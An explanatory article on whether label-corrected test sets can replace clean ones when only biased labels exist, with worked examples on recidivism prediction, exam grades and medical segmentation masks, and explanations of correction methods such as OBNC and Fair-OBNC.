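# Can a label-corrected test set stand in for a clean one when only biased labels are available?

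## What does it mean to score a model on corrected labels?

A classifier is a model that sorts items into classes, such as loan applicants into likely payers and likely defaulters, or scans into healthy and diseased. Developers usually evaluate one on a test set, a collection of items that were not used in training and whose correct answers, called labels, someone has recorded. They compare each prediction with its label and report how often the two match, or a related figure. This assumes that the labels are right. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) therefore distinguishes "risk", the rate at which predictions differ from the truth, from "disagreement rate", the rate at which they differ from labels that may be wrong.

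One remedy for biased labels is label correction, in which an algorithm changes the labels that a statistical rule flags as likely wrong. Evaluators then score the model against the altered set. The score can only be as good as the changes, and the people with the most reason to use label correction have no correct labels to check those changes against.

### An outcome that nobody observes

Courts and parole boards across the United States use risk assessment tools to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Public safety depends on whether people re-offend, but Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) observe in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* that offending is hidden from view. Developers therefore train and test the tools on recorded outcomes, such as re-arrest.

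The two outcomes are far apart. Police learned of almost half of all violent victimizations in 2024, according to *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' summary of the national survey of crime victims. Of the crimes known to them in 2025, police cleared 47.4% of the violent ones and 17.4% of the property ones, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Those shares include some cases that police closed without an arrest. These figures count offences, not people, and someone who offends repeatedly risks arrest each time. They therefore don't give the share of re-offenders whose re-offending goes unrecorded, but they show that it could be large. The record also has errors in the other direction, since police sometimes arrest people who did nothing.

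Each person in such a data set has a true label, Y, which is whether the person re-offended. The observed label, the one in the file, is whether police re-arrested the person. A correction method gives each person a corrected label, C, which either keeps the observed label or reverses it.

The same people can make up different test sets, depending on which labels an evaluator gives them. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023) compares six correction methods using three such sets. The original set comes from public data sets whose labels are assumed to be correct. The biased set, which the paper calls "noisy", has some of those labels altered in a way that depends on group membership. The corrected set is the result of running a correction method on the biased set. A clean test set is one in which every label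 is true, so the original set counts as clean only by assumption. Outside such experiments, an evaluator has the biased set and can produce a corrected one, but has no original set.

### Kinds of label error

The harm done by wrong labels depends on how the errors arose. The simplest kind of error is random label noise, where every label has the same chance of being flipped, as when a clerk makes occasional typing mistakes. Class-dependent noise has one error rate for cases that are truly positive and another for cases that are truly negative. If, in every group, police missed 40% of re-offenders and wrongly arrested 1% of everyone else, the re-arrest labels would have this kind of noise. Label bias is error whose rate or direction differs between groups of people.

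Authors disagree on whether label bias is a kind of label noise. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat it as noise that depends on an item's features as well as its class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes that wider family, in which two items of the same class can have different chances of a wrong label because one is harder than the other. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, distinguish bias from noise. In their account, noise is generic disagreement between recorded and intended labels, while bias is systematic and tied to a particular group, annotator or tool.

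An evaluator also cannot assume the direction of the bias. Surveys suggest that White Americans use or sell drugs at least as often as Black Americans, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found that in police records of violent incidents from 16 states, an arrest followed in 56% of cases when the offender was White and 42% when the offender was Black.

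Diochnos explains that under random noise, the model that is better on the true labels is also expected to do better on the noisy ones. This need not hold when the errors are systematic. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) gives a stylized example in which some neighbourhoods have more police than others. A model that knows a person's neighbourhood predicts arrests better than a simpler model that doesn't, because heavier policing leads to more arrests. But in some versions of the example, the simpler model is better at predicting criminal behaviour, so anyone who chose between the two using arrest labels would pick the wrong one.

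### The measures, on twenty people

The table below shows 20 invented people, ten in group A and ten in group B. A model gives each a risk score from 1 to 20 and predicts re-offence (1) at a score of 11 or above. Five people in each group did re-offend. Police arrested all five in group A but only three of the five in group B, so the other two are labelled negative. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) creates label bias in the same way, by turning a fixed share of one group's positive labels negative. Here the share is two fifths. A correction method then restored the two missing positive labels in group B, but also marked as re-offenders two people in group A who had not re-offended.

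| Score | Group | Prediction | True label | Observed label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 13 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
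| 9 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We first score the model against the true labels. It errs on the people with scores 16, 13, 10 and 8, so its accuracy (the share of predictions that equal the label) is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of truly positive people it predicts as positive, is 8 out of 10. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of truly negative people it predicts as positive, is 2 out of 10.

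AUC, short for "area under the curve", depends only on the ranking, not on the cut-off at 11. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive person has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Ten positives and ten negatives make 100 pairs, and the positive person scores higher in 89 of them, so the AUC is 0.89. We can get the same result faster from the ranks. The positives' ranks add up to 144 in this table, and the smallest total ten people could have is 55 (1 + 2 + … + 10). The difference, 89, divided by the number of pairs is the AUC.

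Fairness measures compare the two groups:

- Demographic parity holds when the model predicts positive equally often in both groups. It does so for 6 of 10 people in A and 4 of 10 in B, a gap of 0.20.
- Equal opportunity holds when the TPRs match. They do, at 4 of 5 in each group, so the gap is zero.
- Predictive equality holds when the FPRs match. The model wrongly flags 2 of the 5 innocent people in A and none of the 5 in B, which makes the predictive equality difference 0.40.
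- Equalized odds demands equal TPRs and equal FPRs together. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report the larger of the two gaps, in this case 0.40.

Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, gives the general form of equalized odds: once the true label is known, a person's group carries no further information about the prediction. The true label thus sits inside the definition, and whoever puts another label in its place computes a different quantity. Repeating the arithmetic with the other two columns of labels gives these results:

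| Measure | Original (true labels) | Biased (observed labels) | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Predictive equality difference | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

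The model and its predictions are identical in all three columns. On the biased set, most of the gap in false positives disappears because two people in group B who re-offended but were never caught by police count as false positives. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova warn that a tool that looks fair as a predictor of re-arrest may be unfair as a predictor of re-offence.

Only the demographic parity row stays constant, and it would do so under any correction whatever. Its formula contains predictions and group membership but no labels. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) counts this as an advantage, since objectively labelled data are often scarce. It also means that correcting the test labels cannot improve the measurement or spoil it. If an evaluator finds that the demographic parity gap on a corrected test set equals the gap on the original,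 the match is a matter of arithmetic and says nothing in favour of the correction method. (A method that deletes suspicious items, instead of relabelling them, could shift the gap by changing who is in the set.)

### Validity and effect

The effect of a correction is the model's score on the corrected test set minus its score on the biased one. In the example, accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, so the effect is 20 percentage points. Anyone who has both sets can compute this. The validity of the corrected score depends instead on how far it is from the score on the clean set, and measuring that requires true labels.

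The correction in the example raised measured accuracy by 20 percentage points without making the measurement more valid. The biased set understated accuracy by ten points, and the corrected set overstates it by ten. The measurement therefore went from pessimistic, making the model look worse than true labels would, to optimistic, making it look better. The correction also increased the error in the measured difference in false positives between the groups. The true difference is 0.40, the biased set put it at 0.11, and the corrected set puts it at zero. Someone who saw only the last two columns might well conclude that correction had removed a distortion and revealed an accurate and nearly fair model.

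Validity can also refer to the labels themselves. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues define a reconstruction score, r, as the share of corrected labels that equal the original ones. Here r is 18 out of 20, or 0.90. The uncorrected labels agree with the truth at the same rate, since each set contains two wrong labels. The results differ because the biased set mislabels two people the model was right about, while the corrected set mislabels the people with scores 16 and 13, whom the model also got wrong. When the model and the corrected label are both wrong, the item is a shared error, and it counts as a success in the accuracy figure. The soundness of results based on these labels therefore can't be judged from a single number for label quality.

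### Correcting training labels and correcting test labels

Most work on faulty labels has focused on training. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly tried to make models more robust and paid less attention to whether the reported performance figures were valid. Correcting training labels carries different risks from correcting test labels, but the two are easy to confuse because many of the same algorithms run on both kinds of data.

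Correcting training labels changes the model. If the correction goes badly, an evaluator with a good test set will see lower accuracy or errors concentrated in one group. Experimenters rely on such test sets. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) uses a clean test set to compare models trained on cleaned labels with models trained on noisy ones. Ceccon and colleagues inject bias into their training and validation data but deliberately leave the test set alone, "for a reliable evaluation". Demographic parity doesn't depend on the test labels, but correcting the training labels can still change it because a different model makes different predictions.

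Correcting test labels changes what the model is scored against but doesn't change the model. If the correction is bad, the score is wrong, and there are no better labels to check it against. The reconstruction score can't help in practice because computing it requires the original labels. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues corrected test data to imitate an evaluator who has no clean labels, and they advise readers to interpret those results carefully because nobody can determine the unbiased labels.

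A held-out test set does not solve the problem if its labels came from the same process as the training labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a classifier, Laya, whose training and test labels came from one generator and so carried the same kind of error. As an outside check, a model from a different family relabelled all 1,065 test items and disagreed with the official label on 37 of them (3.5%). Measured against the official labels, Laya was wrong on 39.9% of these contested items, compared with 12.2% of the rest. The second model's labels could show which items were in doubt, but not which label was right. Settling that would require trusted labels, a small set obtained by a process good enough to treat its answers as true.

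## How far off are results measured on biased labels left uncorrected?

Correcting a test set is worthwhile only if it brings the score closer to the truth. To measure how wrong the uncorrected score is, researchers need a biased label and a better one for every item, so that they can score the same predictions against each. Few data sets have both, and those that do show errors in either direction. Biased labels can exaggerate a gap between groups, hide it, or make the worse of two models look better, so an evaluator who has only those labels does not know which way the score is off.

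### Guessed results and actual results

SchoolPerformance is one of the few data sets with two real labels per item. Lenders and Toon Calders built it from public records of high-school pupils, which include their exam grades, backgrounds and habits (Lenders, 2024, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*). They showed participants short profiles of these pupils, with first names that indicated their sex, and asked them to guess each pupil's grade. Some participants first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school than girls. The guesses, converted into pass or fail, are biased against boys. In an earlier pilot study, participants gave some pupils a lower grade when the same profile had a boy's name.

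The actual exam results serve as the better labels. Lenders argues that they are fair to both sexes because every pupil sat the exam, whereas a rejected loan applicant never can show they would have repaid. Teachers also tend to mark against set criteria, and the pass rate for girls, 84.3%, was only slightly higher than for boys. The results can still reflect unequal chances to prepare, for example because only some families could afford a tutor.

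In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used these data on 856 pupils to compare ten fairness methods. Such methods change the training data, the training procedure or the model's output to treat groups more equally, and each has a setting for how strongly it does so. They trained the models on the guesses, as a developer with only biased labels would have to. They then scored the models on other pupils, once against the guesses and once against the actual results.

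Accuracy seemed to fall as fairness rose when the methods were scored against the guesses, the trade-off that studies of fairness methods usually report, but it rose with fairness when they were scored against the actual results. The ranking of the methods also changed, and those with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. A developer who chose a method by its score on the biased labels would therefore have tended to pick a worse one.

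A small example shows the reversal. Suppose ten boys passed the exam, but the participants expected them to fail. A model that has absorbed this prejudice predicts that all ten will fail, so it scores ten out of ten against the participants' guesses and zero against the actual results. If a fairness method makes the model predict that all ten will pass, the two scores swap. Scoring against the biased labels therefore penalizes the method for changing the predictions it was supposed to change.

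Defrance and colleagues plot this finding as averages over five random splits, and with 856 pupils in the data, each test set is small. But experiments on the same data in *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) had a similar result. Rival methods wrongly appeared to do better when they were evaluated against the biased labels.

Both results come from one set of pupils and one kind of prejudice. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, studied more cases by adding the bias themselves. They took records of school pupils and online students in which men and women had similar pass rates, and assumed that these labels were fair. They then subtracted a penalty from the scores of one sex, added random noise and applied the pass mark again. They varied the penalty to make the bias mild or severe. They trained three types of model, with and without eight methods for reducing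 bias, and scored each on the test set with the original labels and with the biased ones.

Accuracy and equalized odds differed between the biased and fair labels, while the demographic parity gap stayed the same because its formula doesn't use labels. Legast and colleagues found that the generalized entropy index always showed less discrimination on the biased labels than on the fair ones. This index gives each person a benefit of 0 for a wrongly unfavourable decision, 1 for a correct one and 2 for a wrongly favourable one, and measures how unequal the benefits are. They report no consistent direction of error for accuracy or equalized odds, so an evaluator can't correct those figures by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

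### Masks drawn by machine

In medical imaging, a label is often a mask, which marks the points of a scan that belong to a tumour or an organ. Evaluators compare a segmentation model's mask with a reference mask. Having experts draw masks is slow and expensive, so many data sets include masks generated by another model.

The usual measure of agreement is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two masks divided by their combined size. If a radiologist marks 100 points, the model marks 100 and they share 80, the score is 160 divided by 200, or 0.80. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), the formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Points that both masks leave out don't count, because if they did, a model could score well on a small tumour by marking nothing. Intersection over union (IoU) is a stricter measure that divides the overlap by the area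 that at least one mask covers, which in this example gives 80 divided by 120, or 0.67.

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) uses breast MRI scans of 1,506 patients. Each scan has one tumour mask from expert radiologists and another from a program trained on different scans. The researchers treated the expert masks as true. They trained a model on equal numbers of patients from each of three age groups and scored its predictions against both sets of masks.

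The mean Dice score was 0.718 on the machine masks and 0.745 on the expert masks. The gap between the oldest group (55 and over) and the youngest (40 and under) was 0.0559 on the machine masks and 0.0399 on the expert masks. Both errors made the results look worse than they were, and the machine masks inflated the age gap by 40%. Parikh, Das and Feragen call such a distortion the "biased ruler" effect.

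The gap grew because the machine masks were worse for younger patients. If a Dice score above 0.8 counts as a success, the machine masks' success rate for the youngest group was only about 70% of their rate for the oldest. Scoring the model against the machine masks instead of the expert masks therefore lowered the youngest group's score by 0.036 and the oldest group's by 0.020.

An error of this size can affect whether a model is judged fair. By a common rule of thumb, a system has an adverse impact if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. On the expert masks, the model's success rate for the youngest patients was 87% of that for the oldest. On the machine masks it was 81.5%, close to the 80% threshold.

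*Who Decides if AI is Fair?* describes an audit of speech recognition systems in which the labels were transcripts by annotators of the kind AI firms in India typically hire. Measured against these labels, the systems appeared to perform differently for urban and rural speakers. The difference disappeared after a rigorous and expensive cleaning of the labels.

Machine-made labels can also make a model's results look better than they are. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, studied neck MRI scans from a collection in which each scan has either an expert mask or a machine mask, but never both. To get two references for the same scans, they trained one model only on expert masks and used its output as the machine masks for 76 test scans that also had expert masks. This imitates how the collection's own machine masks were made. The model under test was trained on a mixture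 of expert and machine masks.

The tested model's mean Dice score was 0.897 on the expert masks and 0.973 on the machine masks. That model and the one that made the machine masks had both learned partly from the same expert masks, and they made similar mistakes, which inflated the score by 0.076. The program that made the breast masks had learned from other scans, so its mistakes were less likely to match those of the model tested against those masks.

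The neck scans also show how a reference can distort a statistical test. The age groups' median scores differed by up to 2.7 points on the expert masks and 0.6 on the machine masks. But none of 63 tests for differences by sex, race or age was significant on the expert masks, and 11 were on the machine masks, all for age. A significance test compares the difference between groups with the spread within them. That spread was about a quarter as large on the machine masks (0.014, down from 0.058), so a smaller gap could reach significance. Juni and colleagues judge the age gap clinically negligible on either reference and advise auditors to report a gap's size as well as its significance.

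### When the model learns the bias

The breast MRI experiment isolated the effect of the test labels, because the model had trained on expert masks. A team with only biased labels would have to train on them too. Parikh and colleagues examined that situation in a 2026 segmentation study using 30,000 photographs of faces. They shrank the masks for a chosen share of the women, left the men's masks unchanged and trained a model on the resulting set of masks. They then measured how many percentage points higher the model's IoU was for men than for women, first against the altered masks and then against the originals.

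| Share of women's masks shrunk | Gap on the biased masks | Gap on the original masks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 21.0 |

From the first row to the second, the observed gap falls, which looks like progress, but the true gap triples. The gap measured on the biased masks is twice the true gap at 50%, smaller than the true gap at 75%, and barely visible at 100%.

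A likely explanation is that the model reproduces a bias more faithfully when the bias is more consistent. When half of the women's masks are too small, the model cannot predict which ones, so its outlines disagree with many of the labels. When all of them are too small, it learns to outline all women too small. Its predictions then match the biased labels almost as well for women as for men, and the error shows up only when the predictions are compared with the original masks.

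The same crossover appeared in a milder test that used real differences in drawing style. Annotators had outlined cells in microscope images either tightly or loosely, and the loose outlines were about 4% larger. The researchers tinted some of the images and gave a share of the tinted ones the loose outlines. When a quarter of the tinted images had loose outlines, the observed gap was 1.2 points and the true gap was 0.4. When all of them did, the observed gap was 3.0 points and the true gap was 3.8.

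It is less clear how the direction of the drawing error affects the measured gap. With half the masks altered, Parikh and colleagues report an observed gap of 8.28 and a true gap of 1.65 when masks are too large, and 11.4 and 5.5 when they are too small. Biased labels overstate the gap in both cases, but Parikh and colleagues write that they overstate it only when masks are too large and understate it when masks are too small.

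The training run makes a difference too. In a later set of experiments with fewer images and shorter training, shrinking half of the women's masks gave an observed gap of 11.9 and a true gap of 10.7. Enlarging them instead gave 3.7 for both gaps. These are single runs, but they suggest that knowing how the labels went wrong is not enough to predict the error in the score, since it also depends on what the model learned from them.

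Another experiment in that set altered masks in both groups, as might happen if several careless annotators labeled pictures of both men and women, but more often of women. About 85% of the women's masks and 65% of the men's were wrong. The true gap was 8.9 points but the observed gap was 0.7, so an auditor would have missed almost all of it.

Biased labels can also hide a successful repair. Parikh and colleagues built a model that learns a separate outlining style for each group, then outlines everyone in the style of the group with the better masks. With half of the women's masks shrunk, this cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5 and raised the true IoU from 93.1% to 96.7%. Measured on the biased masks, however, the gap rose from 11.5 to 12.0 and the IoU fell from 89.3% to 89.0%, because the repaired model outlined women at their proper size and was marked wrong wherever the masks had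 been shrunk. As with the pupils, anyone comparing the two models on the biased labels would have kept the worse one.

### Auditing the labels without clean masks

If an evaluator can't tell from the score how wrong it is, they might look for errors in the labels instead. Parikh and colleagues adapted confident learning, which looks for labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions. Their audit estimates the rate and direction of label errors in each group without needing clean masks.

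The audit splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model is used to check labels it was trained on. It then sets a threshold for each class. The foreground threshold is the average foreground probability that the model gives to pixels labelled foreground, and the background threshold is calculated the same way. In one run on the faces, the thresholds were 0.90 for foreground and 0.96 for background, so the audit flagged a pixel as a suspected error if an annotator had left it out of the mask but the model gave it a foreground probability of at least 0.90.

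For each image, the audit divides the number of flagged pixels by the area that the annotator or the model marked as foreground. A group's estimated label error rate is the average of these rates across its images. To find the direction of the error, the audit takes the number of flagged pixels that the annotator seems to have wrongly included, subtracts the number that the annotator seems to have left out, and divides by the same area. A negative result suggests that the masks are too small, and a positive one that they are too large.

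On the faces, this worked well for moderate bias. The estimated error rate for men stayed around 3%. For women it was 3.1% with no masks altered, 9.3% with a quarter of them shrunk and 15.0% with half of them shrunk. The estimated direction was negative for shrunken masks and positive for enlarged ones. Making the model overconfident or underconfident barely changed the results, because the thresholds moved with its probabilities.

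A flagged pixel shows only that a model and an annotator disagree, and either could be wrong. On a collection of skin lesion images, the audit estimated an error rate of 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers had altered anything. The masks for darker skin may be worse, or those lesions may be harder to outline. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the collection has no single clean mask per image to check against.

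Developers also cannot use the audit to score a repaired model. After the successful repair on the faces, the estimated error rate for women rose from 4.7 to 5.2 times that for men, because the better outlines matched the shrunken masks less closely. A developer who tried to lower that ratio would be working against the repair.

The audit also becomes less sensitive as the bias becomes complete. For both sexes combined, the estimated error rate on the faces rose from 2.1% with no bias to 7.6% with half of the women's masks shrunk, then fell to 3.1% with all of them shrunk, because the model had learned to draw women too small and its predictions no longer contradicted the labels. When the researchers compared those predictions with the clean masks, the error rate for women was 18.4%. Splitting the data doesn't prevent this, because every part contains the same bias. A low estimate can therefore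 mean either that the labels are good or that they are wrong so consistently that the model has learned to reproduce the errors.

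## How do correction methods decide which labels to change?

Correction methods look for suspicious labels, as the audit of the face masks did, but they also replace them, usually with a model's prediction. The six methods that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared learn only from the biased labels, so each needs a rule for when a prediction should replace the recorded label.

### Letting several models vote

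Polishing Labels has the simplest rule. It trains a set of models, each on a different sample of the data with the labels as recorded, then gives every item the label that most of the models predict. A narrow majority is enough to overturn a label. The method makes only one pass. Nicholson, Zhang and colleagues (2015) adapted it in *Label noise correction methods* from Polishing, an older procedure that also changed the items' features.

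Bayesian Entropy correction trains several Bayesian classifiers on different samples and uses them to estimate the probability of each class for each item. It then calculates the entropy of these probabilities, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, a 60–40 prediction 0.97 and a 95–5 prediction 0.29. The method changes a label only if it differs from the predicted class and the entropy is below a threshold. It repeats this process until it meets a stopping criterion, so a wrong change in one round can influence the next.

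Ordering-Based Label Noise Correction (OBNC) ranks the suspicious labels and changes only those at the top. Feng and Boukir (2015), in *Class noise removal and correction for image classification using ensemble margin*, developed it for image classification. A group of models, trained on the recorded labels, votes on every item. If v models vote and v_y of them agree with the recorded label, the label's margin is

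M = (2v_y − v) / v

The margin is 1 when every model agrees with the label and −1 when none does. OBNC sorts the labels that most models disagree with, starting from the lowest margin, and reverses the first K. The user chooses K.

### OBNC on ten people

Suppose five models predict re-offending from a person's number of prior arrests. They were trained on different samples of a large file, so their cut-offs differ. One predicts re-offending for anyone with three or more prior arrests, and the others use cut-offs of four, five, six and seven. The table shows ten people from the file. Two of them, one with six prior arrests and one with eight, re-offended without being caught.

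| Prior arrests | True label | Observed label | Votes for re-offending | Votes for the observed label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

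Four labels have negative margins. With K set to 2, OBNC reverses the labels of the people with one and eight prior arrests. Reversing the label of the person with eight arrests corrects an error. The person with one arrest did re-offend, although this was unlikely, so reversing that label introduces an error. The number of correct labels therefore stays at eight out of ten.

With K set to 3, OBNC also corrects the label of the person with six prior arrests, making nine labels right. With K set to 4, it wrongly changes the label of the person with five prior arrests, and the number of correct labels falls back to eight. The best K is therefore 3, although only two labels were originally wrong. Even an evaluator who knew how many labels were wrong could not have used that number to choose the best K.

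### Building on labels that look clean

Self-Training Correction first uses a classifier as a filter to flag labels that look wrong, and treats the remaining items as a provisional clean set. It then trains a model on that set and uses it to estimate how likely each flagged label is to be correct. It replaces the least plausible label with the model's prediction and moves that item into the clean set. The method repeats these steps until the share of labels it has corrected reaches a level the user chose in advance.

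Clustering-Based Correction repeatedly groups items with similar features into clusters, using a different number of clusters each time, instead of training a classifier. In each round, an item gets a weight for each class based on its cluster's size and mix of recorded labels, with the cluster's most common class favoured. After the last round, the method adds up each item's weights and assigns the class with the highest total. A person labelled negative who is repeatedly grouped with mostly positive people will therefore be relabelled positive.

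Hybrid Label Noise Correction clusters the data once, gives each cluster a label, and treats an item as high-confidence if its recorded label matches its cluster's. It then trains two very different learning algorithms on the high-confidence items. If both give a low-confidence item the same label, the item takes that label and joins the high-confidence set. The method repeats the training and relabeling until no low-confidence items remain or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Requiring agreement guards against errors specific to one algorithm, but not against an error that both have learned from the same labels.

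Nicholson and colleagues, who devised Self-Training Correction and the clustering method, concluded that only the clustering method consistently improved the labels and the models trained on them. On biased labels, however, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that OBNC had the highest reconstruction score and that the clustering method did not score high.

### When is an unpredictable label a wrong one?

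All six methods assume that a label is probably wrong if the item's features, or the labels of similar items, suggest a different one. *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that this assumption is justified under certain conditions, even when the model checking the labels was trained on the faulty ones.

Let p be the probability that a person with given features is truly positive, and q the probability that their recorded label is positive. If a is the share of true negatives recorded as positive, and b the share of true positives recorded as negative, then

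q = (1 − a − b)p + a

A model trained on the recorded labels learns to estimate q. As long as a and b add up to less than 1, q rises steadily with p, so it still carries information about the true label. Zheng and colleagues show that a label is unlikely to be correct if the model gives it a probability below (1 − |a − b|) / 2. If the model estimated q perfectly, no correct label would fall below that threshold.

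The proof has three conditions:

- The error rates a and b are the same whatever a person's features are.
- The model's estimate of q is close to the true value for everyone.
- Few people have a p near 50%, where a small error in the estimate could put them on the wrong side.

The theorem also defines the "correct" label as the more probable class given the features, not as what actually happened. In the table, most people with one prior arrest don't re-offend, so by this definition the correct label for the person who did is negative. Changing that person's label from positive to negative therefore counts as a success in the theorem, even though the true label is positive.

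Zheng and colleagues checked the result on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They corrupted 20% of the labels at random and found that almost none of the labels in which the model had low confidence were correct. They then based a correction method on the theorem and tested it on Clothing 1M, a set of a million images with naturally occurring label errors. The resulting model was 2.5 to 3 percentage points more accurate than one trained in the standard way. But neither test involved label bias.

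### Why consistent prejudice escapes correction

Label bias breaks the first condition. Suppose police wrongly arrest 1% of those who don't re-offend in either group, but miss 40% of re-offenders in group A and 60% in group B. If the features reveal the group, a well-trained model learns a different relationship for each:

- In group A, q = 0.59p + 0.01.
- In group B, q = 0.39p + 0.01.

Polishing Labels gives a person a positive label when most of its models predict one, which in practice means when q is above 0.5. In group A this requires a p above 0.83, so the method labels many people negative who will probably re-offend. In group B, q never exceeds 0.40, even for someone certain to re-offend, so the models predict a negative label for everyone.

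Of every 100 re-offenders in group B, 60 have a wrong negative label, which the method keeps because it matches the prediction. The other 40 have a correct positive label, which the method changes because it conflicts with the prediction. This reduces the number of correct labels from 40 to zero. OBNC would rank the same 40 labels as suspicious and change as many of them as K allows.

A separate threshold for each group could prevent some of this damage. In group B, the theorem's threshold is (1 − 0.59) / 2, or about 0.21. A re-offender with a p of 0.9 has a q of 0.36, which is above that threshold, so their correct positive label would stay unchanged. But calculating the threshold requires the group's error rates, which an evaluator with only biased labels doesn't know.

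Zheng and colleagues' method does not need those rates. It divides the model's confidence in the recorded label by the model's highest confidence in any class, and changes the label if the ratio is below a number slightly under 1. For the same re-offender, the ratio is 0.36 / 0.64, or 0.56, so the method would change the correct label.

A prejudice is hardest to correct when people apply it consistently. If police miss only a few re-offenders in group B, the wrong labels stand out, but if they miss most of them, the correct labels stand out instead. The face mask audit failed similarly when every woman's mask was too small.

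Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested the six methods against two forms of group-dependent bias. In one, they gave members of a chosen group a positive label with a fixed probability, whatever their original label was. In the other, they also gave everyone else a negative label with the same probability. Although OBNC came closest to restoring the original labels, a model trained on its output was hardly different from one trained on the biased labels. One possible reason is that a method can score well on reconstruction by changing very little. For example, if 80% of the labels are already right, changing none of them gives a score of 0.80.

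### Correcting towards equal outcomes

*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) adapts OBNC to deal with bias. It can train its models without the sensitive attribute, such as age or sex, and without features closely related to it. This is meant to stop the models from learning that one group's labels are usually negative. It can also calculate margins from the models' average scores instead of their votes, which produces fewer ties like the one between the people with one and eight prior arrests.

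The other main change is that Fair-OBNC works down the ranked list of suspicious labels but reverses one only if that brings the groups' shares of positive labels closer together. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 14% of group A and 6% of group B have positive labels. If the user allows each group's share to differ from the overall rate of 10% by up to a tenth of that rate, both shares must be between 9% and 11%. To reach that range, the method has to turn 30 positive labels negative in group A and 30 negative labels positive in group B. It stops there, or earlier if it reaches a maximum number of changes or a minimum margin.

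The researchers tested the method on applications to open bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. One group of applicants was under 50 and the other was 50 or over. The researchers added errors only to the older group's labels. In the scenario below, they relabelled 20% of that group's honest applications as fraud. The table shows the share of honest applications that had a fraud label after each correction. Massaging, an earlier method, uses a single model to choose which labels to change in each group.

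| Method | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 20% |
| OBNC | 19.0% | 16.9% |
| Massaging | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Fair-OBNC | 3.8% | 11.3% |

Massaging made the two groups' labels equally wrong, mostly by removing errors from the older group's labels and adding them to the younger group's. Fair-OBNC removed nearly half of the older group's errors and added fewer to the younger group's labels. Its reconstruction score was 0.924, a small overall gain over the score of about 0.90 that unchanged labels would have received, given that the two groups are about the same size.

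OBNC scored 0.813, far worse than no correction, and labelled 91% of the real frauds as honest. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues blame the difficulty of choosing K. Across the settings they tried, OBNC changed about 27% of the labels on average, many more than were wrong.

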